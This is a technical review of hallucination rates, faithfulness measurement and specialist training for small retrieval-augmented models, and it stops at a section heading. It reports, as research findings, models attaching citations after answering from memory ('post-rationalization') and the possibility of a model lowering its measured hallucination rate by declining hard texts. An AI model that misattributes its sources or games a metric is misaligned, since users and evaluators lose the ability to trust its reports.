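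Researchers usually count unsupported statements as errors even when they are true. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did so when, for example, a model said that a restaurant accepted credit cards but the restaurant's record did not mention payment. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give the example of a subscription plan's support terms, which vary between plans and change over time.

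### Counting unsupported statements

The most direct way to measure unsupported statements is to have people mark them. Niu and colleagues had six models from 2023 answer everyday questions from three web passages, summarize news articles and write overviews of businesses from data records. Two annotators independently marked each of the nearly 18,000 responses. They sorted the marked passages into four types, according to whether the text contradicted the source or added to it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of marked passages.

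The original RAGTruth rates are probably too low, because even careful human annotators miss many unsupported statements. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers marked 408 of the responses again, the number of unsupported passages rose from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from stricter rules or from dividing the text more finely. But Yu and colleagues also reviewed the full test set of 2,675 responses and found 1.68 times as many cases as the original annotators.

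A second method splits the answer into single claims and tests each one. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model first splits each sentence into claims without seeing the passages, so the passages cannot influence the wording. A judge model tests every claim against overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and then against the full text in case the evidence is spread out. In one of their examples, the passages state that a free trial lasts 14 days, that only new users with a verified identity are eligible, and that eligible users may request one seven-day extension.

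| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required. | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days. | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension. | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support. | Not in the passages |

The usual score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

which is 2/5, or 0.40, for this answer. Many benchmarks instead report the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement, and by that rule the whole answer fails. The two measures diverge as answers get longer. If a model's claims are supported 97% of the time and errors are independent, 3% of one-claim answers contain an unsupported statement, but 14% of five-claim answers and 46% of twenty-claim answers do. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the real increase is likely to be smaller.

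The cheapest method gives a judge model the passages and the whole answer and asks for one verdict. The judge can be a general language model or a small model trained only for this task, such as HHEM from Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG systems. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

### Rates for small and large models

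Published hallucination rates, like reading scores, are comparable only within one test. A version of Llama 3.3 70B has a hallucination rate of 2.1% on the RAG tasks of the undated *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*. The same model has a rate of 16.4% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025).

Tamber and colleagues used 511 items, mostly with a few hundred words of source text. They used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and also gave it other models' responses to the same source, with the errors marked by humans. The table gives the share of responses that the judge flagged.

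| Task | Items | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from web passages | 139 | 12.2% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Summarizing news | 150 | 12.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Summarizing especially difficult articles | 72 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 25.0% |
| Describing a business from a data record | 150 | 51.3% | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| All tasks | 511 | 28.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |

These rates are higher than in ordinary use, because the team left out RAGTruth sources on which none of the earlier models had made an error and counted unusable responses as hallucinated. The comparison between models is still useful. The 8B model had 61 more flagged responses than the 70B model, 44 of them on the data records. The difference on news summaries was six responses out of 150, which could be chance, and there was no difference on the difficult articles. The main risk for a small model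 may therefore be structured data, which in a manual means specification sheets and parts lists.

Size does not determine the ranking. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had a rate of 17.0%, almost the same as the 70B Llama. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which reports later results from the same leaderboard, lists Qwen2.5 72B at 20.7%.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, May 2026) tested a simpler task in four languages. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers word for word. A classifier with 140 million parameters labelled each token of the responses as supported or unsupported. The table shows the share of responses with at least one unsupported token.

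| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| German | 17% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Danish | 52% | 13% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 27% | 26% | 18% | 19% |

In English, even the tiny model rarely added unsupported statements, and the larger models were nearly equal. In Danish and Icelandic, the tiny model did far worse. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may raise false alarms, especially in languages with little training data. It was trained on errors that GPT-5-mini deliberately inserted into correct answers, and it may also react to clumsy Danish or Icelandic. The test includes no models between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters, which limits its use for choosing a small model.

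Vectara's own leaderboard uses a harder task. Since late 2025, models have had to summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as law, medicine and technology, and HHEM judges the summaries. The lowest hallucination rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%. In a May 2026 snapshot in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), the rate also rose with capability across three Claude models, from 9.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 10.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Opus 4.7. The prompt tells models not to use inference or outside knowledge, and those that reason more may be more likely to do so anyway.

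Clinical text is even harder for small models. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged 37.8% of the pieces of Qwen3 8B's clinical summaries unfaithful, and 38.3% for HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, a medical model. The test included no larger model, so these figures don't show how much of the problem comes from model size.

### Typical errors

In RAGTruth, unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. Many look like details from the model's memory. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article that attributes a record Apple share price to strong international sales. A claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped to drive the price is plausible and may be true, but the article mentions neither the iPhone X nor emerging markets.

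Some of the models in RAGTruth also treated empty fields in business records as "no", so a blank for outdoor seating could become a statement that the restaurant had none. An empty cell in a specification table could cause the same mistake.

Another common error is to merge two facts. A passage about 3D ultrasound recommended having the scan in weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy, and in weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The response gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. That range is in the passage, so searching for it would not catch the error. When a page covers two valves, the same error can assign the torque for DV-41 to DV-14.

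RAGTruth pools its counts of each error type across all six models, so they do not show which errors are specific to small ones. The models' overall error rates do differ widely. When answering questions, Llama 2 7B added something that was not in the retrieved text or contradicted that text in 52% of its responses, Mistral 7B in 38%, Llama 2 70B in 32% and GPT-4 in 5%. Today's small models probably do better than any of these 2023 models.

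A cited page may not support the statement, which the technician can discover by opening it. The page may also support the statement even though the model did not use it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, in which the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a source that fits. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

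For a torque value, such a citation does little harm, because the technician can still confirm the number on the page. But it hides that the model answered from memory, and the model may give the same answer even after a new edition of the manual changes the number.

### Answer length and question type

In RAGTruth, the rate of unsupported text depended more on the type of task than on the length of the source. Across all six models, 29% of answers to questions, 28% to 31% of news summaries and 69% of business overviews contained unsupported text. Summaries of the shortest third of articles averaged 0.29 unsupported stretches, compared with 0.44 for the longest third. Source length made no difference to answers or business overviews. Vectara found higher rates on longer articles and on more complex ones, such as an extract from a chip's reference manual, which is closer than a news story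 to what a technician would ask about.

Long answers are a particular problem for small models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) compared 11 models on questions without supplied documents. Length alone did not predict the hallucination rate, but smaller models hallucinated disproportionately more when they wrote longer responses and covered more languages. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) set a 100-word limit for summaries, which ranged from 1 to 904 words. Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed closer to the limit than smaller ones, and the 0.5B and 1.5B versions had higher hallucination scores.

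An output format that leaves no room for additions is safer than a request to be brief. For a lookup, the program can ask for only the value, the page and the sentence that contains the value. It can also cap the number of tokens, but a cap that is too low would cut off warnings that belong with the value.

### How far to trust the figures

Different judge models can give different results for the same text. Tamber and colleagues used three judges to check o3-mini's 511 responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The rankings varied less. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models they compared, and differed only on which came first.

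Small models are poor judges of whether a text supports a claim. Bergeron and colleagues report judges' balanced accuracy on 11 collections of human-labeled claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 50.3%, Llama 3.1 8B 70.3%, Qwen3 4B 73.8% and Qwen3 32B 77.6%. Qwen3 0.6B scored 35.0%, worse than guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable verdict. In the Russian test of Baturova and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B's faithfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the average of all the judges, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for the other judges. Gemma's correlation on correctness was 0.94, so a judge that can recognize a right answer may still be unable to tell whether the passages support it.

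A judge's errors also distort the gaps between models:

measured rate = true rate × share of bad answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers flagged

On the difficult articles, the judge that Tamber and colleagues used caught 81% of the summaries with clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones, so a model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 13%. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 25% to roughly 17% and raises Llama 3.1 8B's from 44% to roughly 46%, so the real gap between them is probably wider than the measured one.

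Vectara's detector seems to err in the other direction, by missing bad answers. Yu and colleagues ran it on the 408 responses that researchers had marked a second time. It flagged no good answers but caught only 27% of the bad ones. On the larger set it caught 61% of the bad answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were bad. If it performed the same way on Vectara's leaderboard, a published rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 37% based on the smaller set, or 15% based on the larger one. This is only a rough indication, because Yu and colleagues were comparing the detector with their own system and Vectara's articles differ from theirs. The share of bad answers their own system caught also depended on the model it used as a judge. In the smaller set, it caught 72% with GPT-4o mini and 98% with GLM-4.7.

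A model can also get a good faithfulness score without being useful. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model that only copies the article would avoid hallucinations. The answer "The manual covers valve DV-14" is faithful but does not help the technician. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult texts. For this reason, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized. Faithfulness is therefore informative only together with correctness and the share of questions answered.

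Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. An answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim has a faithfulness of 0.95, whether the unsupported claim is an invented torque value or a harmless remark about the valve's colour. Tamber and colleagues compared unwanted, harmless and questionable hallucinations and found that model rankings changed with the kind counted. Detecting rare errors also requires large tests. If a system makes no severe error in 300 answers, then at 95% confidence its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1%. The owner of a maintenance system should count wrong values, wrong parts and missing warnings separately, on questions from the system's own manuals.

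### What retrieval removes

Retrieval mainly removes errors that come from missing knowledge. In the news-article test, even the smallest models answered most questions correctly once they had the article. Retrieval does not remove the errors a model makes while writing, such as unsupported additions, merged facts and guesses used to fill gaps. It can also make a wrong statement more convincing, because it now appears next to a page number.

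However, the remaining errors are easier to find, because a person or a program can compare each claim with a few hundred words of retrieved text instead of having to research it. That comparison would catch the invented advice about oil, but not the 54 N·m from the superseded manual.

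## Training small models to answer from documents

Most of the small models tested so far were general-purpose and received instructions for using the passages only in the prompt. A developer can instead build this behaviour into a model's parameters by training it on many examples of questions answered from documents.

Fine-tuning typically uses thousands of examples and often changes only a small set of added parameters. Mid-training continues training a base model on billions of tokens. Both methods give the model a question with passages and a target response, then adjust the parameters to make that response more probable. Training usually minimizes the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of the response, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for a token, its −ln *p* falls from 2.30 to 0.11.

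People have written too few suitable examples for mid-training, so developers use larger models to generate them. The small model can learn errors from this synthetic data.

### One training example

The table shows two versions of an invented example for the pump manual. The second version replaces passage 3, so the model should decline to answer. The program supplies the question and the passages, and the model learns to write everything below them.

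| Part | Answerable version | Unanswerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What torque do the cover bolts need on the valve that feeds the cooling circuit? | The same |
| Passage 1 (relevant) | Valve DV-14 feeds the cooling circuit. | The same |
| Passage 2 (irrelevant) | Refit the cover of valve DV-41 and tighten its bolts to 30 N·m. | The same |
| Passage 3 | Refit the cover of valve DV-14 and tighten its bolts to 45 N·m. | Close the inlet before removing the cover of valve DV-14. |
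| Reasoning | Passage 1 identifies the valve as DV-14. Passage 2 is about another valve. Passage 3 gives the torque for DV-14. | Passage 1 identifies the valve as DV-14. Passage 2 is about another valve. Passage 3 is about DV-14 but gives no torque. |
| Quoted evidence | "Valve DV-14 feeds the cooling circuit" (passage 1); "valve DV-14 and tighten its bolts to 45 N·m" (passage 3) | "Valve DV-14 feeds the cooling circuit" (passage 1) |
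| Verdict | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| Answer | 45 N·m | Not enough information |

Passage 2 trains the model to compare part numbers. The new passage 3 is a near miss, the kind of evidence that general models of every size often accept. The reasoning comes first because a model writes its tokens in order, so the answer can build on the reasoning. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) also places an explicit verdict before the answer, so that the model has to determine whether the question is answerable before answering it.

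### RAFT and Honest AI

In *RAFT* (short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) describe a well-known recipe for training with distracting passages. They trained Llama 2 7B on questions that each came with one gold passage and four distractors. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the target responses, with quotations from the passages between special markers. For a question about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, the target response quotes one sentence that links the family to the Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi. It does not use a passage about a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta.

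On HotpotQA, the model trained with RAFT scored 35.3%, or 25.6% when the training responses left out the reasoning. The original Llama scored almost zero with the same passages, mainly because its answers were in the wrong style, so comparing the two exaggerates the gain. A Llama fine-tuned on questions and answers without passages is a fairer baseline, and it scored 4.4% when given passages at test time. On yes-or-no questions about medical research, where style matters less, RAFT scored only slightly higher than that baseline, 73.3% against 71.6%.

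Zhang, Patil and colleagues tested the model only on the kinds of documents it had trained on. Some of their training examples also leave out the gold passage but keep the right answer as the target, which pushes the model to memorize the answer. Memorizing can help with a fixed collection but is risky for a manual that gets new editions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, trained a model to decline instead. They entered a contest that gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for "I don't know", and took away 1 point for a wrong one. In the training data for Llama 2 7B, they kept the answers to comparison questions, yes-or-no questions and questions with a false premise, and replaced all others with "i don't know". The model scored 64.6% on questions with a false premise, the highest in one of the contest's tasks.

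The model's overall score was only 0.096, and a system that always declined would have scored 0. In a separate test on 300 questions, adding retrieval for questions about films raised the score from 0.073 to 0.086. The training taught the model which types of question to decline, but a system that answers from documents has to determine whether the passages it is given contain the answer.

### Pleias-RAG

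The French company Pleias released two specialist models in 2025, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B. The second has 1.2 billion parameters. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, a paper revised in October 2026, describe how they made the training data:

1. A program picked a random excerpt from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain texts, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote a question that the excerpt answers.
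2. A BM25 search with that question collected up to ten excerpts from a pool that usually held 100,000.
3. The program made the task harder. It dropped a random number of excerpts and shuffled the order in half of the examples. In 10% of them it translated either the question or some of the excerpts. In about 5% it swapped the question for an unrelated one, so that the right response was to decline.
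4. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote reasoning and answers with quotations for 4,000 examples. The team corrected these and used them to train a 12-billion-parameter model, which wrote the responses for the full set.

The resulting dataset had 3.1 million examples, about 9.5 billion tokens in total, drawn from administrative documents, old books, scientific texts and web pages. Varying the number of excerpts matters because an earlier version of the model, trained on a fixed number, sometimes made up extra excerpts when it received fewer.

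The finished model first analyses the question and labels it answerable, trivial, in need of reformulation or unclear. If the question needs reformulation, the model writes a better version that a program could send back to the search. It then picks out and ranks the most useful sources, estimates whether they support a full, basic or partial answer or none at all, and writes a draft. Each statement in the final answer should include a literal quotation and the number of its source. For a trivial question, the model goes straight from the analysis to the answer.

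Langlais and colleagues tested the models on three collections of multi-hop questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, against general models such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 4B. They published the scores only as charts, and report that both models lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA and match the best models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, from the same family as the models that wrote the training answers, so it may have favoured answers in that style. According to Pleias, the tests used only the short path for trivial questions. They therefore did not measure how well the models reformulate questions or rank sources.

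Langlais and colleagues also found 864 questions that both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B failed. Pleias-RAG-350M answered 407 of them fully or partly. The smaller model therefore makes different mistakes, which could be useful in a system that combines models. The count leaves out questions that Pleias-RAG-350M failed and the larger models got right, so it doesn't show that the smaller model is better.

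Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their model is weak at declining to answer. When asked for the name of Magnus Carlsen's wife and given sources that discuss the chess player but never mention her, it starts recounting his biography instead. This is probably because the refusal examples in its training data paired questions with completely unrelated sources. The model had little chance to learn to decline when the sources cover the right person but lack the fact.

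A later model from PleIAs, with about 300 million parameters, also quotes its sources. Its file is 328 MB, and it runs offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

### OCC-RAG

Savkin and colleagues trained OCC-RAG-0.6B and OCC-RAG-1.7B from the Qwen3 base models of the same sizes. The 3.25 million training examples come from Wikipedia text and fall into three groups.

**Single facts (2.78 million).** OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrote ten questions about each chosen paragraph. A program searched the pages linked from the same article and kept the 20 most similarly worded paragraphs as distractors.

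To make the 427,000 multi-hop questions, a program turned paragraphs into a graph of linked facts and chose paths through it. gpt-oss-120B then wrote questions that require following those paths. Each path determines the answer before the question is written, which makes the answer easier to verify.

To make the 43,000 refusal examples, a program removed part of the evidence and had a separate model, which can only copy answers from a text, try the question again. If that model no longer found the original answer, the example became a refusal. These near misses are harder than the swapped questions in the Pleias data. Some labels may be wrong, because the copying model can also fail when enough evidence remains. Such examples would teach the small model to decline questions it could answer.

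Qwen3.5-27B then wrote the reasoning. A program discarded responses that lacked a section, gave the wrong answer, or contained more than 1,256 tokens of reasoning or more than ten hesitations such as "Wait". During training, each multi-hop example appeared three times and each single-fact example once. Training on eight Nvidia H100 processors took 28 hours for the larger model and 17 hours for the smaller one.

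Savkin and colleagues used five tests. In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each question came with ten sources. TAT-QA has questions about tables and text in financial reports. ConFiQA passages contain deliberately false facts, and an answer is scored as correct if it follows them. The refusal test uses MuSiQue questions whose evidence is missing. For the results in the table, the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering.

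| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TAT-QA | ConFiQA | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 41.8 | 17.2 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 57.6 | 36.6 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| Pleias-RAG-1B | 48.5 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 37.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 30.7 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 60.9 | 38.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8 | 30.1 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.1 | 41.5 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
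| Qwen3 32B | 71.4 | 49.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

OCC-RAG-1.7B beats the general-purpose 4B Qwen3 on three of the five tests but trails it on the two multi-hop tests. On HotpotQA, it only ties the general-purpose Qwen3 of its own size. Savkin and colleagues claim that their models match or exceed general-purpose models two to six times as large, but this holds mainly for following the passages and declining to answer.

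The refusal column is hard to judge because the published scores do not include how many answerable questions the OCC-RAG models declined. The models missed more than 60% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, and some of those misses may be needless refusals.

A high ConFiQA score is an advantage only if the documents are correct. Savkin and colleagues give the example of a passage in which Charles de Gaulle became the first US president. OCC-RAG-1.7B repeats this, while Llama 3 8B answers George Washington.

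### What a literal quotation proves

A program can verify a literal quotation without a language model by searching for the quoted words in the cited passage. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) converts quotation marks, dashes and spaces to a standard form, then accepts a quotation only if it occurs in one unbroken stretch and has at least two words and eight characters. "45 N·m" would be too short, at six characters. A longer quotation is also more useful to the technician because it can include the valve number.

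The check catches invented and altered quotations, but it does not show that a quotation supports the claim. Langlais and colleagues printed two sample answers by Pleias-RAG-350M that illustrate both points.

The first question asks for the 2011 population of the village at one end of the A5117, an English road. The model correctly answers 4,972, but the same sentence also gives the population as 5,117, a figure it took from the road's number. The quotation attached to that false figure begins "The A5117 runs", where the source has "It runs". A strict check would reject the quotation for this harmless change in wording, so it would flag the false figure only by luck.

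In the second sample, an Italian question asks who first recorded "Act Naturally". The source names Buck Owens and the Buckaroos, but the model answers Lennon-McCartney. Next to its statement that the Beatles recorded the song, the model quotes the words that name Owens. The quotation is literal, so it would pass the check even though it contradicts the answer. Langlais and colleagues present this sample as a success.

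In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and attach a literal quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and a judge model separately decided whether they fully supported the claim.

| Model | Claims with a literal quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
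| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. When the team searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the model's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the evidence was usually there and the model had quoted too little of it. The last three models, all lightweight, often miscopied the words or attached no quotation. Pleias trains its models to copy and attach quotations, but the study included no specialist models, and neither specialist's makers report how often its quotations are exact.

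OCC-RAG's citations are harder to check this way. Savkin and colleagues describe them as grounded in literal quotes, but their printed training example paraphrases the passages and cites them by number. A program could confirm that a cited passage exists, but it would have no quoted words to look up.

Another design avoids copying errors. The program numbers the pieces of each source, the model outputs the number of the piece it is citing, and the program inserts the original text. Langlais and colleagues believe that Anthropic's citation feature works like this. They chose generated quotations instead because inserted pieces can be as long as a paragraph and so are slow to check. For a small model that often miscopies, inserting longer quotations may still be better.

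### Gains over general models of the same size

Specialist training helps most at the smallest sizes. Averaged over the five tests, OCC-RAG-0.6B scored 15 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B in thinking mode, while OCC-RAG-1.7B led Qwen3 1.7B by 6 points. The two OCC-RAG models differed by only 3.3 points on HotpotQA and 0.3 on refusal. Part of the steep drop in general models' scores below 1 billion parameters may therefore come from their training and not from a lack of capacity.

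Thinking mode is an easier option to try first because it needs no training. It raised Qwen3 0.6B's score on the refusal test from 6.3% to 70.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B's from 54.7% to 82.8%. The extra reasoning slows down every answer, and OCC-RAG's reasoning traces are designed to be shorter.

Training can also make a small model's answers less correct. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B on 2.2 million examples, rewarding it for answers similar to reference answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, faithfulness rose from 0.639 to 0.681, but correctness fell from 0.636 for the original model to 0.541. The 10.8% improvement they report is over their own earlier model. They suspect that the judge's preference for long answers raised the original model's scores.

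Nearly all the published scores for Pleias-RAG and OCC-RAG come from the teams that built them. The Pleias row in the table above is the closest to an outside test, though it comes from a competitor. In that row, Pleias-RAG-1B scores well below the general Qwen3 1.7B in thinking mode on every test, whereas Pleias reports parity with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Answer formats may explain some of the difference. The refusal test checks for the exact phrase "Not enough information", which OCC-RAG learned in training, and TAT-QA measures word overlap, which penalizes long answers with quotations.

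Neither paper includes the small general models of late 2026, such as LFM3-1.7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B. OCC-RAG-1.7B only ties with the 2025 Qwen3 of its size on HotpotQA, so a newer general model may well beat it. The specialist models also handle much less text than these general models. Training examples for OCC-RAG had at most 6,144 tokens, and the Pleias-RAG models have a context of 4,096, which is enough for a few passages but not a whole manual. According to the model card for occ-ai's *OCC-RAG-1.7B*, the model is unsuited to general chat and its training covered at most three hops.

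### New domains and languages

Test questions that resemble the training data can make a specialist model look better than it would be on a factory's manuals. Savkin and colleagues built their multi-hop examples from paragraphs in MuSiQue's training set, and MuSiQue also supplies two of their five tests. The test questions are different, but the passages have the same style and the facts link together in the same way. HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, is based on Wikipedia. TAT-QA is better evidence of transfer because it uses financial reports. On TAT-QA, OCC-RAG led general Qwen3 models of the same size by 8.7 points at 0.6B and 6.2 at 1.7B. The test left out questions that require arithmetic or counting, so it covers only answers that the model can copy from the reports.

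Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested transfer more directly in *TriageRAG*. They trained Qwen3 4B on 16,000 general examples of answering from passages, then gave it exam-style questions from three fields, with five retrieved passages per question. The last row shows the model after further RAFT-style training on questions it had generated from texts in the field.

| Qwen3 4B | Medicine | Computer science |
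|---|---|---|
| No passages | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| Passages, no extra training | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Passages, general training | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| Passages, general and RAFT-style training | 64.1% | 67.3% |

General training raised the average score in medicine, almost entirely because of one set of yes-or-no questions about research papers. It raised the average by less than a point in natural science and lowered it in computer science. In computer science, passages lowered the untrained model's score, and the RAFT-style training recovered most of that loss but did not beat the model's score from memory.

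The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. A method that kept only questions for which the search had found the evidence scored 61.8% in computer science, lower than the untrained model with passages. Varshney and Yadav conclude that a model that never sees a failed search in training learns to trust bad passages. Their own method, which adds examples with unhelpful passages, scored 68.2%. As in RAFT, the model still has to give the answer in those examples, which suits exams on general knowledge. For a model that answers from a private manual, the target response in those examples should be "not enough information" instead.

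The only evidence for languages other than English comes from Pleias. Langlais and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to translate HotpotQA into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The Pleias models scored almost as well on these translations as in English, while other small models' scores fell by 10% to 35%. The translated examples in the training data probably helped. But the wrong answer about "Act Naturally" came from the Italian test, so anyone relying on the result should have a speaker of the language read a sample of the answers. OCC-RAG's training data came from English Wikipedia, and all five of its tests are in English.

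## Checking answers and passing doubtful ones to a larger model

Even a well-trained small model gets some answers wrong, so many systems check its answers before the user sees them. The small model writes an answer from the passages, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker can be a simple rule, a second model or the small model's own confidence score. The program delivers accepted answers and escalates the rest, passing those questions to a larger model or a person. A chain of models that works this way is called a cascade.

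If the small model outputs "45 N·m" and cites a page that gives this torque for valve DV-14, the answer should go straight to the technician. If the model adds invented advice to oil the threads, the checker should reject the answer and pass the question to a larger model or an experienced colleague.

### A worked example

Suppose the small model answers 1,000 questions and 100 of the answers contain an unsupported statement. The checker catches 80 of these and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good answers.

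| | Unsupported answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Delivered | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Without the check, 10% of the answers would be unsupported. Of the 830 answers that the system delivers directly, 2.4% are. In exchange, the system passes on 90 questions that already had a good answer. The cost per question is

cost = small-model cost + share passed on × large-model cost

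If the small model costs 1 unit per answer and the large one 20, the average cost per question is 1 + 0.17 × 20 = 4.4 units, against 20 for sending every question to the large model. This leaves out the checker, which would raise the total to 5.4 if it cost as much as the small model. A colleague would be slower, taking nearly six hours for the 170 questions at two minutes per answer.

The 2.4% does not include errors by the larger model, whose 170 questions are probably harder than average. If it gets 10% of them wrong, users receive 20 + 17 = 37 bad answers per 1,000. Suppose the larger model would give 30 bad answers if it handled all 1,000 questions. Compared with that, escalation saves 15,600 units but adds seven bad answers, so it pays only if a bad answer costs less than about 2,200 units, the price of about 110 large-model answers. A bad answer that leads to a stripped bolt could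 easily cost more. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) makes a similar calculation for Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o. Without retrieval, GPT-4o had the lower expected total cost despite its higher price per request, because it was more accurate, but the smaller models became competitive when retrieval was added.

As the small model improves, a larger share of escalations becomes unnecessary. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would catch 16 of them and reject 98 supported ones, so 86% of the escalations would be unnecessary.

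### Rules and entailment models

The check that needs the least computation is a fixed rule. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 with retrieval on a Raspberry Pi 5. They asked 100 questions that the documents answered, 100 on topics that the documents covered without answering the question, and 100 about other subjects. The 1.5B model replied to 30% of the questions with a citation marker and no answer. A rule that turned these empty replies into abstentions cut the share of wrong replies among those delivered from 81% to 46% without losing a correct answer, but it did not catch false statements.

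The program can check an answer's content with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The program combines the question and answer into a statement, such as "The cover bolts on valve DV-14 take 45 N·m", and compares it with each passage. It accepts the answer if at least one passage implies the statement with a high enough probability.

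The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the Raspberry Pi test, the entailment model reached only 0.50 to 0.64, and about a tenth of the correct answers got a probability below 0.001. Part of the problem was the rewriting program, which fell back on a clumsy template for 26% to 35% of the answers. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added this check to their other safeguards, the share of unanswerable questions on covered topics that the 3B and 7B models declined rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the system also withheld 5 to 7 points of correct answers. A larger entailment model with better rewriting might do better.

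Checking whether the answer's words occur in a passage did not help either. The 7B model gave 23 answers to unanswerable questions on covered topics, and 22 of them matched a stretch of a retrieved passage.

### HalluGuard and other fine-tuned judges

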